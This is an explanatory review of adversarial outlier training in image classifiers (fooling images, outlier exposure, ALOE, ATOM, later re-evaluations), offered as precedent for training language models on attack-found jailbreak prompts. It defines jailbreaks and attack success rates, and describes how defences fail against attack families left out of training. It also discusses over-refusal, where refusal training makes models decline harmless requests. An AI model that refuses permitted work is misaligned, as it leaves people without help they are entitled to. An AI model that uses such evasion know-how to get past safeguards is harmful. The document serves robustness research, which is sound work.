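# Training on adversarial outliers in image classifiers as a precedent for training language models on attack-found prompts

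## What does it mean to train a model on inputs found by attack?

Training on inputs found by attack is a way to make machine-learning models more reliable. A person or program searches for inputs that a model gets wrong. Developers then pair each input with the correct response, add the pairs to the training data and train the model again. Researchers used this method in the 2010s on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Developers now use a version of it on language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, to teach them to decline requests they should not fulfill and questions they cannot answer.

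In an early trial on images, described in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images to fool a network that reads handwritten digits. They kept the images the network labelled most confidently, altered them at random and repeated the process. Within 50 rounds they had images that no person would recognise as digits but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. They put these images into an eleventh class, "fooling images", and retrained the network. The new network classified the old fooling images correctly, but a new search found others that fooled it, and this continued through many rounds of retraining. The same problem has recurred in later uses of the method.

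### Why a classifier can be confident about a meaningless image

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into percentages with the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where z_k is the score for class k. The largest of these percentages is the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier of traffic signs has three classes and gives a picture the scores 5, 2 and 1. Its confidence in the top class is about 94%. If all three scores double, the confidence rises to 99.7%, because the exponential turns a modest lead into near-certainty. The percentages also have to add up to 100, which leaves no share for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

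Researchers disagree about why the scores are so lopsided on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give a proof for a common kind of network that is piecewise linear. Far enough out in almost any direction, the network's scores grow in proportion to the distance, the gaps between them grow too, and the confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not directly apply to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a maximum. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) calls the intuition misleading for high-dimensional inputs. It argues that a deep network filters its input for features that help with its task, and that the network's confidence reflects how strongly those features appear and how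 familiar their combination is.

The fooling images better fit the account based on features. In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues attacked a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's median confidence was only 22% for images evolved from static, even after 20,000 generations, but 88% for images evolved from regular patterns after 5,000. Many of the patterned images contained some mark of the class, such as the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, or red stitching on a white background for a baseball. To be labeled a starfish, an image needs only the features that distinguish starfish from the other 999 classes.

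### Outliers, adversarial examples and perturbation sets

In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) quote a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to "deviate markedly" from the others. They point out that someone still has to decide what counts as "markedly". For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, it is more workable to define an outlier as an input that belongs to none of the classes and that the classifier should reject. An in-distribution input is one of the kind the model was built to handle. For a traffic-sign classifier, a photograph of a speed-limit sign is in-distribution and a photograph of a mailbox is an outlier.

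The detector is the part of the system that accepts or rejects an image. It can be as simple as a threshold on confidence, since classifiers tend to be somewhat less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when their confidence is high on both. It can also be an extra "none of these" class. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) improved such detectors by training the classifier on a large collected set of outliers as well as on its own classes, a method still called "outlier exposure."

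An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model gets it wrong. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes the well-known case of stop signs that vision systems misread as speed-limit signs. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks on the classifier, which turn one class into another, from attacks on the detector. The altered stop sign is an attack on the classifier, because a stop sign is a legitimate input and only the label is wrong. An adversarial outlier is an attack on the detector. The attacker starts with something that belongs to no class, such as the mailbox, and changes it until the detector accepts it. The classifier may well then read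 it as a speed limit of 70.

No defence can cover every possible change, because an attacker with unlimited freedom could replace the mailbox with a real traffic sign. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore starts by defining the perturbation set, which is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the paper's experiments, it contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues chose this set to stand for "looks the same to a person", and they say that richer notions of similarity remain to be found. Adversarial training searches for the worst change in the set and then trains the model on the result.

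### Refusal, abstention and jailbreak prompts

A language model has no fixed list of classes, but it should decline some requests, for two different reasons. Refusal is declining a request because an answer would do harm, as when a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email account. Abstention is declining because the model doesn't know the answer or because there isn't one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The question is harmless and the model could answer it if it knew the weight, so a good reply asks for the weight.

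The literature uses the term more loosely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts refusal on grounds of harm as a form of abstention, alongside expressions of doubt and "I don't know". The narrower usage is better for describing what training has taught a model, since a model could learn to decline dangerous requests and still invent a dose for the dog. Test sets already separate the two behaviors. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) lists SORRY-Bench for harmful requests and UnknownBench for questions beyond a model's knowledge.

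A jailbreak prompt changes how a request is presented so that a model gives a harmful answer to a request it would refuse in plain words. People find some jailbreaks by trying one framing after another, and programs find others by searching automatically. "Attack-found prompt" is a broader term for any prompt that a person or program found by looking for inputs that make a model misbehave, whether by giving a harmful answer or by inventing a fact.

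### Two ways for training to miss the test

The error of a detector under attack fits in one line. In the notation of Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, slightly simplified, the error of a detector G is

$$\text{error}(G;\,Q,\,\Omega) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\;\max_{\delta\in\Omega}\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,G(x+\delta)\ \text{accepts}\,\big]$$

Here x is an outlier from a source Q, δ is a change from the perturbation set Ω, and the bracket equals 1 if the detector accepts the altered outlier and 0 if it rejects it. The formula takes the maximum over δ because the attacker needs only one change that works, and E averages the result over the outliers. Suppose the detector accepts two of 100 unaltered outliers. With no changes allowed, the error is 2%. If at least one change in Ω gets the detector to accept 60 of the 100, the error is 60%, however many other changes fail. Chen and colleagues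 apply this maximum in one of the tests in *ATOM*. They made 75 damaged copies of each outlier, using 15 kinds of damage at five strengths, and counted only the copy that the detector scored as most in-distribution.

The source of outliers and the set of changes used in training may each differ from what the model meets in use, so there can be a mismatch in Q, in Ω, or in both. Mądry and colleagues can guarantee that no allowed attack will succeed if training reduces the worst-case error to zero, but the guarantee holds only for changes in the set and for inputs like those in the training data.

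If every training outlier is a very grainy picture, a detector can fit the training data perfectly by learning to reject anything grainy. It would then accept a sharp, unaltered photograph of a mailbox, even when that photograph is an outlier it should reject. Something close to this happened when Hendrycks and colleagues tried noise-distorted images as training outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. In the same work, however, a classifier of house numbers trained to reject ordinary photographs from the web also detected emojis and letters from street signs. The photographs were more varied than the noise, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

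The example for Ω uses the same mailbox with a different attack. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and training covers every change of up to 0.03 per pixel. The attacker blurs the picture. Where a pixel of 0.9 sits beside one of 0.1, averaging the two moves each by 0.4, more than thirteen times the limit. The blurred picture still looks like a mailbox, but the training search could not have reached it. A detector can do much worse on changed outliers than on untouched ones when training allows for no changes at all, as in plain outlier exposure. Chen and colleagues tested a detector of that kind on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It wrongly accepted 3.66% of untouched outliers and 99.94% of outliers with small adversarial changes.

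An input can therefore be "unforeseen" in two ways. The unaltered original can come from a source that training did not include, or the attack family can be new, where an attack family is all the inputs that one method of attack can reach. Both apply to language models, where x is a harmful request, δ is whatever the attacker does to its presentation, and "gives a harmful answer" replaces "accepts". A model can fail on a plainly worded request of a kind that training never covered, or on a familiar request disguised in a new way.

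### Measures

The false acceptance rate is the share of outliers that a detector accepts as in-distribution. It means little without the share of normal images wrongly rejected, because a detector that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of normal images, then count the outliers it accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, then count the normal images it wrongly rejects. The two figures are not interchangeable, though both are called the false positive rate.

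AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If three normal images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three outliers score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the outlier scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, Hendrycks and Gimpel could report 90% for the digit classifier even though its average confidence on noise was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still. An attack can push AUROC below 50%. It fell to 0.34% for the detector with 99.94% false acceptance, which means the altered outliers nearly always got lower outlier scores than normal images.

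The counterpart of false acceptance for language models is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends on how many attempts the attacker has per request and on who decides whether an answer is harmful. The judge is often another language model, and such judges make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues used an automatic judge for the simpler task of deciding whether a reply counts as an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

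Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, corresponds to an image classifier wrongly rejecting normal images. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which training a model to refuse also made it refuse requests it should have answered. A lower attack success rate therefore counts as progress only if it does not come from more over-refusal.

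### The question

In reported results, training protects an image classifier against the attacks and outliers its developers anticipated, but much less against unforeseen ones. Does the same hold when developers train language models on prompts found by attack?

The answer would be yes if, after training, attack success dropped steeply for the attack families in the training data and far less for families left out of it, or if the model refused the harmful requests it had trained on but answered comparable ones from a new source, with over-refusal about the same throughout. The answer would be no if attack success fell roughly as far on the omitted families and sources as on the included ones. A new attack that sometimes works is not by itself evidence of a yes, because attacks the model has trained on may sometimes work too. Even against attacks inside its own perturbation set, the ten-class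 photograph network of Mądry and colleagues classified only 46% of images correctly. The answer may also differ between Q and Ω, since a model could resist new disguises and still comply with a new kind of request. Either answer depends on knowing what the training data contained, which is straightforward when researchers deliberately hold back an attack family and much harder when a company does not disclose its training data.

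## How were image classifiers trained to reject adversarial outliers?

Nguyen and colleagues made an early attempt to train against adversarial outliers by adding an eleventh class to their digit classifier. Later researchers also trained on whatever images an attack found, but they ran the attack during training and started it from noise or from photographs taken from the web.

### Retraining on fooling images

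Nguyen and colleagues generated all their retraining images with one kind of small network, which computes each pixel's brightness or colour from its coordinates. It uses functions such as the sine, so its images have a lot of repetition and symmetry. For each retraining, they added a sample of these images to the extra class, half from the last generation and half from the first, before selection had much effect. They then trained a new classifier on the enlarged data, evolved new images to fool it and added those to the same class for the next round.

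The fresh search matters because many fooling images work well only on the network they were evolved against, so a test on the old images would have shown little. Nguyen and colleagues showed such images to a second digit classifier that differed from the first only in its random starting weights. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 27% of the images.

The digit experiment used MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. The first retraining added 6,000 fooling images and each later one added 1,000 more, producing 14 networks after the original. By the end, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. Some new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence. The median confidence was 97.4% for the first retrained network, fell to 72.5% and 76.1% for two later ones, and was 99.2% for the last. The error rate on real digits stayed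 near 1% throughout.

Retraining worked better on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the second experiment. Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 fooling images into a 1,001st class and retrained the network once, which took about ten days. When they searched for new fooling images, the network's median confidence in them was 11.7%, down from 88.1% before retraining. The original network's median confidence on real photographs was 60.3%, so the new fooling images were mostly no longer convincing. The improvement required giving the fooling class about seven times as many images as an ordinary class, an imbalance that made no difference on the digits.

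Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the generator's patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible because a digit is a few strokes on a plain background, and the generator can draw strokes. They also tested the retrained photograph network on 70 images that website visitors had bred with the same kind of generator by picking the ones they liked. The network put 45 of the 70 (64%) into the fooling class, although it had not been trained on images like them. Yet people could recognise these pictures and had named them after objects, and a network without the fooling class often gave a related label. The retrained network had apparently learned to reject a style of drawing, whether or not the drawing showed a recognisable object.

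The protection therefore extended to new images from the generator used in retraining, but it is unknown whether it would have extended to images from a different generator. Nguyen and colleagues had two other ways of making fooling images for the photograph network. One evolved them pixel by pixel from static, and the other, gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusted all the pixels in whatever direction raised the network's confidence. Both had produced images that the original network classified with at least 99% confidence, but the paper reports no test of the retrained network on either kind.

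### Outlier exposure and the uniform target

Hendrycks and colleagues left out the extra class. In outlier exposure the classifier keeps its K original classes and learns to spread its confidence evenly over them when the input is an outlier. For images, they took a trained classifier and trained it further to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O}\big[H(x)\big], \qquad H(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x)$$

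D is the set of normal training images with their labels. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class y gets a high probability. O is the set of outliers, and H is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's output. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy on the normal classes hardly changed, and used 0.5 for images.

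With ten classes, H is lowest when every class gets 10%, and its value there is ln 10, about 2.30. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a mailbox 91% for one class and 1% for each of the other nine. Then

$$H = -\tfrac{1}{10}\,(\ln 0.91 + 9\ln 0.01) \approx 4.15$$

Almost all of this comes from the nine small probabilities, because ln 0.01 is −4.6 and ln 0.91 is only −0.09. The gradient of H with respect to a class's score is that class's probability minus one tenth, which is 0.81 for the leading class and −0.09 for each of the others. A training step therefore lowers the leading score and raises the other nine.

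For classifiers of small photographs, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number, and a sample of 50,000 images worked almost as well as a much larger one. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using outliers from a limited number of other classes. They scored it on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector. The score was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and further classes added almost nothing.

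"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" compared real outliers with artificial ones from a generative network that learns to draw images near the edge of the normal data. At a threshold that caught 95% of outliers, a plain CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly rejected 32.3% of normal images. Training with the artificial outliers raised this to 37.3%, and adding outlier exposure with real photographs cut it to 11.8%. The artificial outliers may have been too uniform to teach a general rule, as the noise-distorted images were.

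In side experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a separate reject class also benefited from outlier exposure but did not detect outliers as well as the uniform target. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection on the hardest test images but slightly weakened detection of plain noise. They concluded that outliers close to the normal data are not enough to train a detector. Outliers that are too distant are also a problem, because the network can separate them from normal data by superficial cues. In experiments with text classifiers, detection improved significantly when they first processed the outlier text to look more like the normal text.

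### What the inner search adds

Outlier exposure trains on each outlier unaltered. Suppose that after training the classifier gives the mailbox 19% for one class and 9% for each of the other nine. H is then 2.33, close to its minimum, and the gradient on the leading score is only 0.09, so more training on this photograph would change the classifier little. An attacker may still be able to change the pixels slightly and bring the output back to 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others. For that altered image, H is again 4.15 and the gradient on the leading score is nine times as large. Adversarial training finds the altered image and trains the classifier on it.

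The usual search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues had used to train classifiers against altered normal images. It starts with a random change from the perturbation set. At each step, it computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's brightness would increase the loss, then changes the pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. It reduces any change that exceeds the allowed limit to that limit. After a set number of steps, training updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image, and the next search runs against the updated network. In the fooling-image experiment, each attack ran to completion against a fully trained network before a new one was trained, for 14 retrainings in all. Here the search is much shorter, but it runs for every batch of training images.

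Hein and colleagues applied this search to noise. Half of their noise images were training photographs with the pixels shuffled and half were random values, and they smoothed both kinds so that the noise had some larger structure. They built their method in two stages. The first, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training data and penalises the logarithm of the classifier's highest class probability on them. Like H, this penalty is lowest when all classes get the same probability. The second, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), applies the penalty at the worst point near each noise image:

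$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{noise}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_{k}\;\ln p_k(z+\delta)$$

The condition under the first maximum limits the change in each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That allows very large changes, but noise altered this much still looks like noise, so a low-confidence output remains correct.

On CIFAR-10, CEDA lowered average confidence on new noise images from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes. But when Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point of highest confidence, the average was 98.5% for CEDA, hardly better than the 100% of an ordinary classifier, and 11.2% for ACET. The search took 200 steps, compared with 40 in training, so ACET had not merely adapted to a weak attack. All three networks had about the same classification error on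 normal photographs.

The inner search adds less when simple examples already cover the nearby inputs. On MNIST, CEDA, which trains without this search, held average confidence on attacked noise to 10.2%, compared with 16.2% for ACET. Searching around noise also may not help with real photographs. Images from CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 other classes, got an average confidence of 76.4% from both the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and the one trained with ACET. The search had widened the region of low confidence around each noise image, but these photographs lay outside it.

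Piecewise linear networks tend to become confident far from their training data, and ACET moves the high-confidence region outward without removing this tendency. Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by increasing factors, far beyond valid pixel values, until the CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for the ordinary network and 45.3 for ACET. This shift made a large practical difference within the range of real pictures. When they clipped the same images to valid pixel values, the ordinary network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them, compared with 3.4% for ACET.

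### Altering normal images as well

An attacker can also make a detector fail in the other direction. A slight change to a real stop sign may lead the detector to reject it, and the car then has no sign to act on. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, proposed a method called ALOE that searches for the worst change to both kinds of image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{\delta\in\Omega}\big[-\ln p_y(x+\delta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O}\;\max_{\delta\in\Omega}\,H(x+\delta)$$

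In the first term, the search changes a normal image to make its correct class less likely, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. This is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. In the second, the search changes an outlier to make the output as uneven as possible, and the network learns to give the altered outlier an even output. If Ω contains only the zero change, both searches disappear and the objective is ordinary outlier exposure. Chen and colleagues kept λ at 0.5 and took their outliers from the same web collection as Hendrycks and colleagues. Their default budget was 1/255 per pixel, which is one step on the usual brightness scale.

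They also trained two reduced versions, which show how much each part contributes. The table gives false acceptance rates on CIFAR-10 at a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of normal images. In the last column, the attacker has altered the normal images as well as the outliers.

| Training | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, no search | 4.47% | 99.99% |
| Search on normal images, no outliers | 66.99% | 98.44% |
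| Search on normal images, outliers unaltered | 10.46% | 88.91% |
| Search on both (ALOE) | 5.47% | 53.99% |

Adversarial training on normal images alone barely improved the detector's performance under attack. Without an attack, that detector did worse than an ordinary classifier, which accepted 51.67% of outliers. Most of ALOE's improvement came from searching for adversarial changes to the outliers during training. But it still accepted more than half of the outliers when an attack changed each pixel by one brightness step.

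The way ALOE searches around normal images may account for part of that. The first term is computed on a change that lowers the probability of the correct class, often by raising the probability of another class. A confidence-based detector would accept such an image, though the classifier would mislabel it. The attack in the test instead pushes the output for a normal image towards uniform, so that the detector rejects it. Because the two searches have different objectives, training on one may not fully protect against the other, even with the same budget.

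### Choosing which outliers to train on

The same group's later method, ATOM, or adversarial training with informative outlier mining, brings back the extra class. Chen and colleagues give the classifier K + 1 outputs, where the last means "none of these", and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O_t}\;\max_{\delta\in\Omega}\big[-\ln p_{K+1}(x+\delta)\big]$$

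The first term has no inner search. ATOM trains on unaltered normal images, so it does not specifically protect against changes that make the detector reject a real stop sign. The second term searches for the change that most reduces the probability of "none of these". If the network assigns the mailbox a 98% probability of being in that class, the loss is 0.02. If the search can lower that probability to 5%, the loss is 3.0, and the network learns from the altered mailbox. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 and the budget to 8/255, and used five search steps of 2/255. They altered only half of the outliers in each batch so that the detector would still recognize ordinary outliers.

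After training, the detector rejects an image if the probability of the extra class reaches a threshold. Otherwise the classifier picks the most likely of the K normal classes. An extra class has an advantage over a uniform target when a normal image is ambiguous. A badly written digit may get 50% for 4 and 50% for 9, and a detector that relies on confidence might reject it. With an extra class, the network can split its probability between 4 and 9 and still give almost none to the extra class.

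The subscript in O_t indicates that the set of training outliers changes from one pass through the data to the next. Chen and colleagues noticed that a network trained on random outliers soon finds nearly all of them easy. By the 30th of 100 passes, most outliers had a probability close to 1 for the extra class. At 99.9% the loss is 0.001, so such images barely affect the network. ATOM therefore selects its outliers before each pass. For CIFAR-10 the selection works like this:

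1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the web collection.
2. Compute the current network's probability for "none of these" on each image, without altering any of them.
3. Sort the images from the lowest probability to the highest, so that the ones the network finds hardest come first.
4. Skip the first 50,000 and keep the next 100,000.
5. Train for one pass with the kept images as outliers, using the inner search on half of each batch.

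Chen and colleagues call the share to skip q, and here it is 0.125. They skip the hardest outliers because some of them are not outliers. CIFAR-10 is a labelled part of the web collection, and although Chen and colleagues removed the images that appear in both, the rest of the collection still contains some pictures of the same kinds of things. A network that has learned its classes well will give these pictures a low probability for the extra class, and training it to reject them would teach it to reject normal images. Sorting by this probability does not separate deceptive outliers from unlabelled normal images, so skipping removes both. For CIFAR-100 the best setting was 0.5, which skips 200,000 images. For a classifier of house numbers it was zero, since hardly any web photographs resemble house numbers. Zero was also best for all three classifiers when Chen and colleagues took outliers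 from random crops of ImageNet photographs, which contain far fewer near-duplicates.

Chen and colleagues support the selection with a proof for a simplified case. The normal data form a round cloud in d dimensions, and the detector accepts everything inside a ball around its estimate of the cloud's centre. An outlier near the cloud's edge helps distinguish a well-placed ball from a badly placed one, whereas a distant outlier falls outside both. In one setting, the number of normal images needed falls from roughly d^{3/4} to roughly the square root of d. With 10,000 dimensions, that means about 100 images instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The error bound holds for any source of test outliers that rarely come close to the cloud, but only for changes within the budget. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real images are more complicated than this model.

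Selection and inner search worked better together than either did alone. On CIFAR-10, the false acceptance rate for outliers attacked within the budget was 99.90% with selection alone, 44.31% with the search alone and 20.55% with both. Using both, as ATOM does, also lengthened training to an estimated 21 hours for one network, compared with 5 hours for plain outlier exposure.

How q was chosen also affects which attacks count as unforeseen. Chen and colleagues tested five values on 10,000 held-out web images, both unaltered and under attack, and picked the one with the best average result. One of the attacks used the same 75 kinds and strengths of image damage that later tested whether ATOM resists attacks missing from its training. The network was not trained on any damaged images, but results on them had already counted toward the choice of q.

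## Which outliers did those image classifiers still accept?

Chen and colleagues tested ATOM on outliers from six collections not used in its training, including house numbers, textures and several sets of scene photographs. For the house-number classifier, they used CIFAR-10 images as outliers instead of house numbers. They tested each outlier in four forms. The first was the unaltered image. The second was the image after a pixel attack with the same budget as in training, 8/255, but with 40 search steps instead of five. The third, damaged form was the worst of 75 copies with noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts, none of which had appeared in training. The fourth, combined form was that worst copy after the same pixel attack.

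The table gives ATOM's false acceptance rates, averaged over the six collections, at a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of normal images.

| Form of the outlier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.69% | 32.30% | 0.07% |
| Pixel attack, as in training | 20.55% | 38.72% | 7.02% |
| Damage, absent from training | 25.26% | 93.15% | 5.47% |
| Damage, then pixel attack | 38.89% | 93.44% | 96.33% |

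Some attacks are harder to resist than others even without special training, so plain outlier exposure is a useful baseline for these rates. On CIFAR-100, a detector trained with outlier exposure accepted practically every outlier under either the pixel attack or damage. ATOM, whose training included the pixel attack but not damage, cut acceptance by 61% for the pixel attack and by only 7% for damage. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure again accepted nearly everything under the pixel attack but only 56.25% under damage, and ATOM cut those rates by 79% and 55%. ATOM's training therefore helped more against the pixel attack on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it also helped considerably against damage.

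The gap on CIFAR-10 between the pixel attack and damage is small, and it reversed in two checks. When Chen and colleagues gave the pixel attack 100 steps and five random restarts, ATOM's false acceptance rate rose from 20.55% to 26.88%, slightly above the rate for damage. With a different network design, ATOM accepted 33.66% of outliers under the pixel attack and 13.17% under damage, so it resisted the unforeseen attack, damage, better. On CIFAR-100 the gap remained large in both checks. ATOM's CIFAR-10 results weaken the evidence for the pattern, but the main counterexample comes from another method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training.

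The house-number classifier resisted the pixel attack and the damage separately but accepted nearly everything when an attacker combined them. In training, the inner search starts from undamaged photographs, so it never tests small changes to damaged ones. The detector probably rejected most damaged images by a small margin, so a slight further change was enough to get them accepted.

The damage figures are high partly because the attacker gets 75 tries per image. If a detector had a 3% chance of accepting each damaged copy, and the copies were independent, it would accept at least one copy of about 90% of images. Real copies of one photograph resemble each other, so the effect is smaller, but 93.15% still does not mean that a little fog gets an outlier past the CIFAR-100 detector nearly every time. Even with the worst copy of each outlier, the detector's AUROC was 72%, well above chance.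 Chen and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points may be accidental.

### The source of the outliers

Acceptance rates differed greatly between sources, which the averages don't show. Two of the six collections contain photographs from the same scene dataset, LSUN. Chen and colleagues made one by cutting a small patch at random from each photograph, and the other by shrinking each whole photograph to the size of those patches. Under the pixel attack, ATOM's CIFAR-10 detector accepted 0.38% of the patches and 52.76% of the shrunken photographs. Without an attack, it accepted less than 1% of either, so a test on unaltered outliers would not have revealed the difference. Resistance to a familiar attack can therefore depend heavily on the image the attacker starts from.

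The choice of training outliers mattered just as much. When Chen and colleagues replaced the web collection with random crops of ImageNet photographs, the house-number detector accepted 7.30% of outliers under the combined attack, down from 96.33%. The CIFAR-100 detector accepted 57.79% of damaged outliers, down from 93.15%. Training still included no damaged images, so better outliers had improved resistance even to a type of attack not used in training.

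Part of that gain did not depend on ATOM, because plain outlier exposure also improved with the new outliers. Its acceptance rate for damaged images fell from 99.96% to 86.83% on CIFAR-100. With the ImageNet crops, ATOM still accepted about three times as many CIFAR-100 outliers under damage as under the pixel attack, where it accepted 18.32%. On CIFAR-10, the crops more than halved the acceptance rate under the combined attack but raised it for unaltered outliers from 1.69% to 4.08%.

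### What selection and search each contributed

ATOM needed both its selection of difficult outliers and its inner search to resist the pixel attack. Chen and colleagues also tested each part alone on damaged outliers. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with only the selection accepted 30.58% of them, and one trained with only the search accepted 42.28%.

Adding the search to selection reduced acceptance of outliers under the pixel attack by 79 points. It reduced acceptance under damage by only about five points, and a second run might change that difference. Adding selection to the search reduced acceptance under damage by 17 points. So most of ATOM's resistance to unseen damage came from selection, while the search mainly protected against the attack it imitated.

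The size of the changes may explain this. The search moves the detector's boundary a small distance away from each training outlier, in directions a pixel attack can reach, but blur or fog can change an image much more. Selection tightens the boundary around the normal images, so a damaged mailbox is more likely to stay outside it, whatever the damage. A tight boundary alone gives almost no protection against an attack that searches for changes the detector will accept. Under the combined attack, the network trained with selection alone accepted 99.99% of outliers, compared with 65.17% for the network trained with the search alone and 38.89% for the one trained with both.

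On CIFAR-100, neither selection nor the search did much against damage on its own. The classifier still accepted 98.17% of damaged outliers with selection alone and 99.70% with the search alone. The boundary may have been too loose to start with, since it had to enclose 100 classes and the classifier accepted 32.30% of unaltered outliers even with both parts.

### The re-evaluation of 2022

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) also cast doubt on how much the defences protected against the attacks they had trained on. It retested earlier defences with an attack that changed pixels by up to 8/255 and directly targeted the detector's score. The outliers came from eight collections, including handwritten digits, birds, flowers and scenes. When the attack altered both normal images and outliers, every earlier method tested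 had an AUROC below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

The table gives some of Azizmalayeri and colleagues' AUROC figures for CIFAR-10. The vision transformer, a newer kind of network, had no adversarial training. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) uses only normal images. ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method.

| Method | No attack | Outliers altered | Normal images altered | Both altered |
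|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 99.5% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 44.7% | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% | 28.7% |
| HAT | 82.1% | 64.8% | 61.3% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.3% |

Altering both kinds of image makes the test much harder than altering only one. Suppose a normal image has an outlier score of 0.3, an outlier has 0.7, and an attacker can move any score by 0.25. Raising the normal image's score to 0.55 or lowering the outlier's to 0.45 leaves the two in the right order, but doing both reverses them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that altering both effectively doubles the budget, and they consider it more reasonable in practice to alter only one. On that milder test, some earlier defences did slightly better than chance.

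The size of the budget accounts for another part of the drop. ALOE's default was 1/255, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained and then attacked it and the other adversarially trained baselines at 8/255. When they attacked both in-distribution images and outliers at half that budget, HAT's AUROC was 63.3% instead of 41.5%, and a few other earlier defences also rose above 50%.

A stronger attack finds worse changes within the same budget. The clearest case is OSAD, or open-set adversarial defence, which trains on altered normal images and adds layers that try to remove the alterations. Its developers had tested it with attacks on the classifier's label. Such an attack lowered its AUROC as a detector only from 82.7% to 81.3%. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues aimed the attack at the detector instead, with the same budget, AUROC fell to 54.4%. Adding more search steps made less difference,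 since ten were already enough for HAT and OSAD.

These failures came from pixel changes within the limit used in training, so they are evidence of weaker protection against the anticipated attack, not of a failure to carry protection over to a new attack family. A defence that barely resists the attack it was trained on has little protection to carry over to other attacks.

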